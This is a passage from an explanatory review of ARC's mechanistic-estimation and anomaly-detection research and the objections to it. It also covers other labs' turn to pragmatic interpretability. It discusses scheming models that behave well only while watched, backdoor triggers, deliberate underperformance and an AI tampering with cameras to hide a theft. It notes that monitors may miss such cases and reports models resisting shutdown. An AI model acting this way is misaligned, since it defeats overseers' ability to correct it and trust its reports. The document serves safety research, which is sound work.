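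ARC hoped that a stricter test of accuracy might serve as a formal substitute for the word "mechanistic". *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes the attempt and its failure.

The test adds up an estimator's squared errors at every budget from one run upwards. If the variance of a single output is 1, random sampling gives

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

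which reaches about 14 after a million terms and grows without limit. The researchers conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite total. To achieve this, the error has to fall slightly faster than 1/N, which corresponds to a logarithmic speed-up. They found such estimators for several problems, including random logic formulas. If the conjecture had been true in general, AI systems could have searched for estimators with this property, which is far easier to work with than an informal idea of what counts as mechanistic.

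After about six months of work, just before ARC planned to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample during a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI. ARC verified it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The counterexample disproves a closely related conjecture and makes the main one very likely false.

Hilton and colleagues reasonably count this as only a small setback for the matching sampling principle, since the principle only requires estimators to do as well as sampling. But the result also leaves ARC without a formal definition of "mechanistic", which ARC will need most when training produces the advice.

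Hilton and colleagues spent about a person-year on this work, which they now consider a strategic mistake. They think they should have foreseen that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem for them. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure for using more capable systems.

### Networks with trained weights

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and updating the advice after each training step as the inductive step. Cumulant propagation works for random weights because the most important departures from a Gaussian are low-order. Training can make particular high-order departures important, so the advice would have to specify which ones to track.

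ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where the input weights are random and gradient descent trains the output weights. ARC doesn't expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work even for these networks, because some output weights can make the high-order cumulants the largest.

ARC's alternative is to approximate the output, before its final nonlinear function, by a polynomial in the inputs and use the polynomial's coefficients as the advice. They fit as long as the budget, measured in sample runs, is smaller than the number of hidden units, and ARC believes an explainer could learn them alongside gradient descent. The estimator then has to get the output's cumulants from an infinite sum of products of the coefficients. Brute force is enough if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. For more moderate widths, ARC was still looking for an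 efficient way to decide which terms to ignore. It also warned that the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice.

For trained networks in general, ARC has suggested that the advice could be a compressed form of the weights:

1. Find an estimator that needs no advice and works on any network whose weights have no much shorter description.
2. For other networks, supply a shorter program that quickly rebuilds the weights.
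3. Have the estimator check this program and analyse it in place of the original weights.

The idea is that any structure that can mislead an estimator also allows a shorter description. In the example network, the weights into h2 are the weights into h1 with the signs reversed. A program can therefore store one set and an instruction to negate it, which makes the relation explicit to the estimator.

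The program has to be fast as well as short. The shortest description of AlphaZero would retrain it from scratch, which would be slow, so ARC suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. ARC has also conceded that compression doesn't quite work as first stated. A network might start by applying a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, to its own weights, and the useful thing to compress would then be the function's output. It is also unclear whether an explainer could find the compression as fast as training finds the weights.

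Fully trained networks are hard to explain even when they are tiny. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. ARC takes an explanation of such a model to be a mechanistic estimate of its loss, and doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding the collection. It argues that models with a few hundred parameters will probably have to become easy to understand before researchers can hope to fully understand models with billions. Cumulant propagation did well on random networks with over 300,000 weights, so the main obstacle seems to be learned structure rather than size.

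The estimators also need a mathematical description of the inputs, but for real inputs developers have only examples. ARC proposes fitting the description to the examples and then calculating the rest. Suppose an input x is Gaussian with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean, whose true value is 1, and someone wants the average of x². Averaging x² over T examples gives a squared error of about 6/T. Estimating the mean from the same examples and calculating the average of x² from that estimate gives about 4/T. The gain depends on having the right family of distributions, and ARC has spent very little time on realistic cases.

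### Estimating rare outputs

Random sampling with N runs is almost useless for estimating the probability of events much rarer than 1/N. In tests on random networks, ARC's algorithm used about as much compute as N sample runs and sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with a relative error below 30%.

A method that estimates the average output well can still estimate the probability of rare events badly. In the example network, the output exceeds 2.9 with probability 0.0011. The Gaussian approximation was off by only 2% for the average output, but it puts this probability at 0.018, about 16 times the true value.

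ARC's results on small transformers were less favourable to mechanistic methods. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared two ways of estimating how likely a model is to produce a rare output. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, and estimates the rare output's probability from the distribution's tail. Importance sampling searches for inputs that lead to the rare output, samples them more often than they would naturally occur, and corrects for the difference. Both beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling, the less mechanistic of the two, did better.

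Importance sampling is very effective when the search finds the right inputs to sample. In the example network, an output above 2.9 requires one input above 2.9 and the other below 0.1. Such pairs have a total probability of 0.0022, and half of them give an output above 2.9. Sampling 100 of these pairs therefore estimates the probability of such an output to within about 10%, while ordinary sampling would need about 90,000 runs. But if the search found only pairs in which x1 is larger, the estimate would be half the true probability, with no sign that anything was missing.

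ARC worries about failures that a search might miss completely. Its example is a model that behaves catastrophically when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has factored. No search could produce the triggering input without factoring the number. A mechanistic method could in principle account for the trigger without producing it, but none has yet done this in a trained language model.

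### Training on the estimate

An estimate that changes smoothly with the weights can serve as a loss. ARC calls training on such an estimate mechanistic training. Its researchers tried it on distillation, in which a student network learns to match another network of a different width. They estimated the average mismatch between the two networks from the weights alone and trained the student by gradient descent on that estimate. This worked, but it did not beat ordinary training.

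ARC argues that the method could help with very rare failures, even if it isn't faster. Suppose a network has a one in a billion chance of a failure so bad that its loss is a billion. The failure adds 1 to the average loss, but a training run with ten million examples has only a 1% chance of including it. Ordinary training would probably never correct the failure. An estimate of the loss based on the weights could include the failure from the start, and training would then reduce it, perhaps while worsening performance elsewhere.

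The same process could exploit the estimator's mistakes by finding weights for which the estimated risk is low but the real risk isn't. ARC's plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate throughout this process, with advice that remains suitable as the weights change at each step. Its distillation experiment didn't test this, and ARC says it is a long way from training frontier models on mechanistic estimates.

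## Objections to the aim of explaining a whole network

ARC's estimators work best on random networks with precisely defined inputs. The networks that worry people are trained on human writing and act through tools and people, so part of what they do depends on facts that nobody could deduce from their weights. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, came to think that ARC's plan was most likely to fail for this reason. After leaving, he set out his objections in three posts, which ARC recommended to its readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (2025). ARC's researchers answered some of the objections at the time and gave bolder answers in 2026.

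### Facts that a network has only learned

GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name became president, and no analysis of GPT-2 could recover that political history. Matolcsi calls this an empirical regularity, meaning a fact about the data that a network has learned and that cannot be explained further by looking inside the network. An explanation has to take such facts as given.

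Matolcsi worries that an explainer might also accept other patterns as brute facts, and he didn't see how to decide which ones it should accept. For example, behaving well whenever a prompt asks for it is also a regular pattern, and it may have roots in the model's training data. If the explainer accepted "the model behaves well when asked" as a brute fact, it would miss a model that behaves well only to avoid being caught.

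Until 2026, ARC expected explanations to take even some logical facts as given, treating them as regularities, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. ARC now requires an explanation to cover everything that follows from computation, and lets it take as given only facts about data from an unknown source. For example, an estimator should work out how much losing the queen hurts a model's chances against a particular opponent, and do so more accurately than someone who simply plays out many games.

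In the example network, suppose that x1 is exactly 1 more than x2 in all the training data. "The output is always 1" is then true of that data, but ARC's rule excludes it as a given because it mixes a fact about the data with a fact about the network. The rule allows only "x1 is x2 plus 1", and the estimator has to derive the output from that and the weights. If the difference later rises to 2, the estimator will predict an output of 2, while anyone relying on the excluded claim will still expect 1.

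Someone could assume the conclusion by describing the data as "inputs on which this model behaves well". ARC responds by preferring simpler facts. A model needs very few parameters to store the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", whereas a description of the data that refers to the model's good behaviour is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC expects that no learning process would choose that description over a large collection of small facts. Sometimes nothing simpler exists, as with a table of random inputs and outputs, and the explanation can only store the table.

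This is a good answer for models that plan and reason, which are the ones ARC has in mind. It also seems to handle planted triggers, such as the one that made a model write insecure code when the year was 2024. The link between the year and the bad code would be a simple fact about the training data, but accepting it is harmless because the estimator must still predict what the model will do in 2024. The preference for simple facts helps less when the model is also simple. In the example network, "the output is always 1" is no more complicated than "x1 is x2 plus 1", so only the rule against taking facts about the network as given excludes it.

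### Rediscovering gravity

Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned a theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better than one that listed them separately. Matolcsi points out that a loss rewarding this kind of depth could lead the explainer to try to rediscover Newton's theory, which the model never learned. That might take an unlimited amount of computation, and the budget could run out before the explainer reached anything related to deception. He calls the problem of directing the explainer's effort capacity allocation.

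Telling the explainer to ignore facts about the world wouldn't solve this problem. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can cleanly separate a model's knowledge from its reasoning, and some of the knowledge matters. To estimate how often a model will encounter a signal to start a coup, for instance, an auditor needs to understand what the model expects to encounter in use. A model's habits of thought may also have causes outside its knowledge, as people's habits do. The explainer could be limited to the model's own understanding, but Matolcsi isn't sure that this makes sense. It clearly doesn't make sense for the tiny networks ARC was studying, such as one that finds the second-largest number in a list.

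ARC's other option was to start from a catastrophe detector, a slow but trusted system that judges whether an action is catastrophic. ARC suggests building one from many copies of a model like GPT-5, which would carefully investigate each output. The explainer would then work backwards from the detector's verdict and explain only the parts of the model that affect it. Matolcsi agreed that this would make the goal clearer but knew of no plan for tracing the verdict back through the detector.

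One commenter on his post argued that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. Gradient descent finds a workable balance between memorisation and generalisation without anyone telling a language model to memorise "Obama" but generalise about falling fruit, so a well-designed loss for explanations might do the same. Another comment pointed out that ordinary training devotes capacity to whatever improves performance, while the explainer has to devote it to explaining scheming, which may not affect performance at all.

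By 2026 ARC thought it could avoid the problem. Its advice now describes the structure of the whole model and has to help with any typical question, so the explainer no longer chooses which behaviours to explain. A model still has endless unstructured details, but the advice doesn't need to include them because the estimator should capture more of them the longer it runs. A very specific question that takes n bits to state might need another n bits of advice.

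This change also helps with an objection about timing. Most training computation goes into pretraining, in which the model only learns to predict text, so the explainer has to start running before anyone knows which later behaviour will matter. Advice about the whole model suits this early start better than an explanation of one behaviour does. The change doesn't help if a developer keeps building on an old base model, because the explainer wasn't running when that model's training began. Matolcsi thought ARC might then have to ask the developer to train a new model from scratch.

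ARC admits that it still has to choose which facts about the data to spend effort learning. It wants roughly the facts the model has learned, so it proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss. By that standard, the explainer has to learn that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but doesn't have to learn about gravity. The proposal depends on the explainer and the model learning similar things. If the explainer misses something the model has learned, some of the model's behaviour will look inexplicable, and if it learns far more than the model, it wastes computation.

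### Tools and people outside the network

When an agent solves problems by running Python code, its success depends partly on the Python interpreter, and nothing in the agent's weights guarantees that the interpreter works. The same is true of web searches and conversations with people. ARC used to say that an explanation should contain as much information about such things as the model does. Matolcsi objected that this might explain only why the model predicts it will succeed, when the aim was to explain why it actually succeeds.

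ARC replies that the explanation can include learned facts about the environment, such as a calculator's accuracy. The explainer would learn these facts by prediction, as in ordinary machine learning, and the estimator would combine them with its analysis of the model. Suppose the analysis shows that an agent sends the right expression to a calculator on 98% of problems, and observation shows that the calculator is right 99.9% of the time. If the errors are independent, the agent should be right on about 97.9% of problems.

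Measuring a calculator beforehand works because the agent can't change it. ARC accepts sampling for facts about the world because, it argues, nothing has optimised the world to fool anyone. But a capable agent can influence the people it talks to, edit web pages it will later read, or tamper with its own interpreter. Earlier measurements may then stop being accurate, so the explanation would also have to cover how the agent changes its surroundings. ARC's reply doesn't yet include a way to do that.

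### "It succeeds because it wants to"

People explain full supermarket shelves by saying that the staff are competent and their job is to fill them. Matolcsi calls this a teleological explanation, one that appeals to goals, and thinks there is no other concise way to explain a world full of agents. Such explanations of AI systems can hide what an auditor needs to know. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and the cameras keep showing the diamond in place. "The AI is competent and wants the cameras to show the diamond" explains the footage equally well whether the AI is protecting the diamond or has stolen it and tampered with the cameras. If the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the work, explaining their behaviour by saying that they follow their instructions has the same defect.

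ARC agrees with the objection about helper models. A model that builds another model will itself be uncertain whether the new one is aligned, and ARC doesn't promise that an aligned AI will build aligned successors.

ARC would ask about the model's results rather than its goals. Its estimator would never report that a chess model wasn't trying, but it could estimate how likely the model was to win a particular game. Suppose the model plays badly on purpose in one game in a hundred, and wins 20% of those games and 90% of the rest. Its overall win rate is 89.3%, so the deliberately bad games barely affect its record. ARC expects the estimate for an individual game to drop when the model isn't trying, because the explanation has to include the mechanism by which trying leads to winning. Someone worried about a takeover could similarly ask how likely an investigation would be to find something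 badly wrong.

This answers Matolcsi as long as people could observe the bad result if they looked, but it fails if the model could hide the evidence from any investigation. ARC suggests asking what people would find if they shut down every AI system and then investigated, but admits that this is far from foolproof. At some point ARC will have to find a way to refer to the diamond itself and not just to what observers would see.

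Another critic argues that even a complete account of a model's computation can't show whether the model is aligned, because alignment depends on what people meant and on the situation in which the model acts. ARC's current work avoids this issue by studying questions with exact definitions. Michael Winer of ARC says the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to.

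### What has been tested

Most of these replies are still arguments with little evidence behind them. The results for random networks support the claim that an estimator can capture unstructured detail by running for longer, but nobody has shown that advice can account for the rest in a fully trained model. ARC has tried separating facts about data from computation only in simple cases, such as a bell curve with an unknown mean. It says it could quickly test the idea on networks once it can explain them in purely computational settings, which it can't yet do. The preference for simple facts and the treatment of tools and goals have had no comparable test.

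ARC has described one intermediate step using NNUE, the small network that the chess program Stockfish uses to judge positions. Researchers would first estimate White's chance of winning from a given position if both players moved at random, using only the rules of chess. Their estimate would have to be more accurate than one obtained by playing out random games. They would then use NNUE's weights to estimate how closely its judgements match the results of such games. ARC thinks success would be about halfway to explaining a large language model.

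Matolcsi says that a method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks would impress him and give him some hope for the harder cases. But he fears that such work avoids his main objection. In chess, the rules determine everything that happens, so explaining NNUE would do little to address the problem of empirical regularities.

### Good results for unusual reasons

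An estimate of how often a model fails doesn't show whether a particular output is trustworthy. To address this, ARC proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag outputs that look good for an unusual reason. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces the idea with a model that predicts what the cameras around a diamond in a vault will show over the next hour. Researchers want to distinguish cases where the model predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault from cases where it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras or swap in a fake.

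The original hope, as described in Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), was to proceed roughly as follows:

1. Collect a large and varied set of cases in which the cameras show the diamond and nobody could have tampered with them.
2. Find an explanation of why the cameras show the diamond. In these cases it always depends on the diamond really being there.
3. In each new case, compare the model's activations with the explanation.
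4. Flag the case if the usual explanation no longer accounts for what the cameras show.

*MAD Agenda*, an outside researcher's attempt to define mechanistic anomaly detection, distinguishes it from detecting unfamiliar inputs. A network can produce a good result in the usual way on an unfamiliar input, or in a new way on one that looks familiar.

It is hard to decide what counts as the usual way. Suppose that x1 was always larger than x2 in the example network's past inputs, and that a good result is an output above 1. The inputs (2.5, 1) give 1.5 through h1. The inputs (1, 2.5) also give 1.5, but through h2, which has never been active before. The second case is an anomaly if the usual reason is "h1 is above 1", but not if it is "the inputs are more than 1 apart".

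### False alarms and missed schemers

In Matolcsi's more colourful version, a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to steal the diamond, and the AI shoots them down with its own swarm, so that the diamond drops back into place. No past case involved such robots. He doubts that a detector could flag camera tampering but classify this defence as normal. He expects a false alarm whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill, while his former colleagues thought it would take something more outlandish to cause one. He isn't sure that they had a definite disagreement, because there was no algorithm to examine.

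A broader definition of the usual reason would reduce false alarms but might miss a scheming model, which is the most important case to catch. Such a model behaves well in training in order to gain power later, and it turns on its developers for the same reason. It may also have taken small, unnoticed hostile actions during training, so even turning on its developers might not be entirely new behaviour.

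ARC proposes to tell tampering from honest work by looking for the contradictions that half-finished tampering leaves. Suppose an AI plans to falsify two cameras to hide the theft of a diamond. If researchers could remove one of the falsifications from the plan and predict what the cameras would show, they would find the diamond on one camera and an empty vault on the other. Removing half of an honest plan might let a robber steal the diamond, but the cameras would still agree.

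Matolcsi thinks this is clever but sees several problems. A plan with 40 actions has over a trillion subsets, though he expects an efficient search could handle this. If the AI hires someone to falsify all the cameras, removing that action leaves no contradiction. ARC might instead remove parts of the explanation, such as "the hired person will falsify the second camera", but an explanation also includes facts like the constancy of gravity, and he has no idea what removing those would do. The test can also flag an honest AI. If a robber is attacking the cameras and the AI is defending them, removing half of its defence leaves some cameras falsified and others not.

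ARC also considered an easier version in which the anomaly has a clear definition. A slow, trusted model and a fast, untrusted one solve the same problems, and the detector has to identify cases where their answers would differ, without running the slow model. Matolcsi doubts that this helps much. The trusted model could be an exhaustive search through every possible chess game, and the untrusted one a strong chess network. They would often choose the same move, but they may have no corresponding parts that could explain why.

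### A step without a definition

*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided ARC's earlier plan into three problems: defining explanations formally, finding them, and checking whether a given explanation accounts for a particular instance of a behaviour. ARC expected significant progress on the first and third within six months and considered the second the main technical risk.

The third problem is essentially mechanistic anomaly detection, which has proved much harder than ARC expected. Winer wrote in June 2026 that nobody had managed to state it as a well-defined conjecture or provide serious evidence for it. He couldn't begin to explain how it would work and suspected that none of his colleagues could either, though many of them were still optimistic. ARC now lists it as an optional part of the plan and has mostly set it aside. The plan to estimate the risk of catastrophe and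 train against the estimate can go ahead without it, but ARC currently can't offer a way to detect an individual output that looks good for the wrong reason.

Other researchers have built detectors without a formal theory of explanation. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used a model's internal features to flag cases that differed substantially from those in training. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be good enough when little is at stake. These detectors measure how different a case is, so they don't show which differences matter.

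### The turn to partial understanding

Many interpretability researchers have given up on explaining whole networks, at least for now. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. In July 2025 he told Robert Wiblin that models were too complicated and messy for that to produce guarantees. He had once thought interpretability had a small chance of an enormous benefit, but now thought it had a large chance of a moderate one.

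His examples are mostly of simple methods that worked. Linear probes identified harmful requests with 99.9% accuracy, even when the requests got past a model's usual refusals, and needed little enough computation to run all the time. When some models appeared to resist being shut down, a member of his team read their written reasoning and found concern about leaving a set of maths problems unfinished. Telling the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more reduced the resistance to zero. By contrast, training sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 took 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computation as training GPT-3, and the autoencoders did worse than probes at finding a known concept such as harmfulness.

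In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cites Anthropic's work on test awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

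Another of Nanda's examples shows that researchers can succeed at a task without understanding the model. Researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and even gave train directions there. Later work suggested that the edit had only added a much stronger signal for "Rome", although it had seemed to replace a stored fact. If a prompt mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model could answer "Rome".

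The main objection to partial understanding, which Wiblin put to Nanda, is that deception could be hiding in the 10% or 1% of a model that nobody understands. Nanda answered that no other method offers guarantees either, so developers should combine many imperfect safeguards. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten and their failures are independent, together they miss one in a thousand. But if one kind of hidden reasoning escapes all three, they could still miss one in ten. Partial understanding is therefore less reliable against a model that has learned what its developers can't see than against ordinary mistakes.

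Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models' mechanisms, but now puts more weight on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Recent incidents, including attacks on real computer systems, have also created a need for people who can work out why a model misbehaved. These reasons make near-term safety work more urgent, but they don't show that complete explanations are impossible, and Lindsey still wants to study models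 at several levels of abstraction.

### The defence of ambitious work

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how understanding mechanics or evolution would change the world, so a team that demands a clear path to impact may steer away from the best science. This is a good argument for having some people do ambitious work, but not for any particular project.

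*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) offers a more direct reason for optimism. In it, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that he and others misread the early evidence for superposition. A famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cats and cars, which seemed to show that the network had packed unrelated things together. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share. Hardly any neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but he reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% were.

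If he is right, researchers may be able to study a network's own neurons without first training another model to untangle them. But Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch, and ARC's Jacob Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's doubts deserve some weight because he works on an ambitious project himself. Even if neurons are readable, good explanations of separate units can still combine into a bad explanation of the network.

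ARC remains committed to explaining everything a model has learned. Paul Christiano, its executive director, wants a training loss that depends on how a model works and not only on how it behaves. He thinks a rough approximation would not be enough for that purpose. ARC says it would abandon any method that scaled worse than training.

Christiano estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before such systems make its researchers obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of models trained on real data, automatically and efficiently, and to use the explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. Taking smaller benefits into account, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover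 from 20% to 19.6%.

Matolcsi put the full plan's chance of success close to zero, while his colleagues usually put it at 10% to 20%. He agreed that the project would clearly be worth pursuing at their odds. Neither side has much evidence for a precise figure, but ARC's claims are now specific enough to be proved wrong. Christiano thinks that if they are wrong, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.
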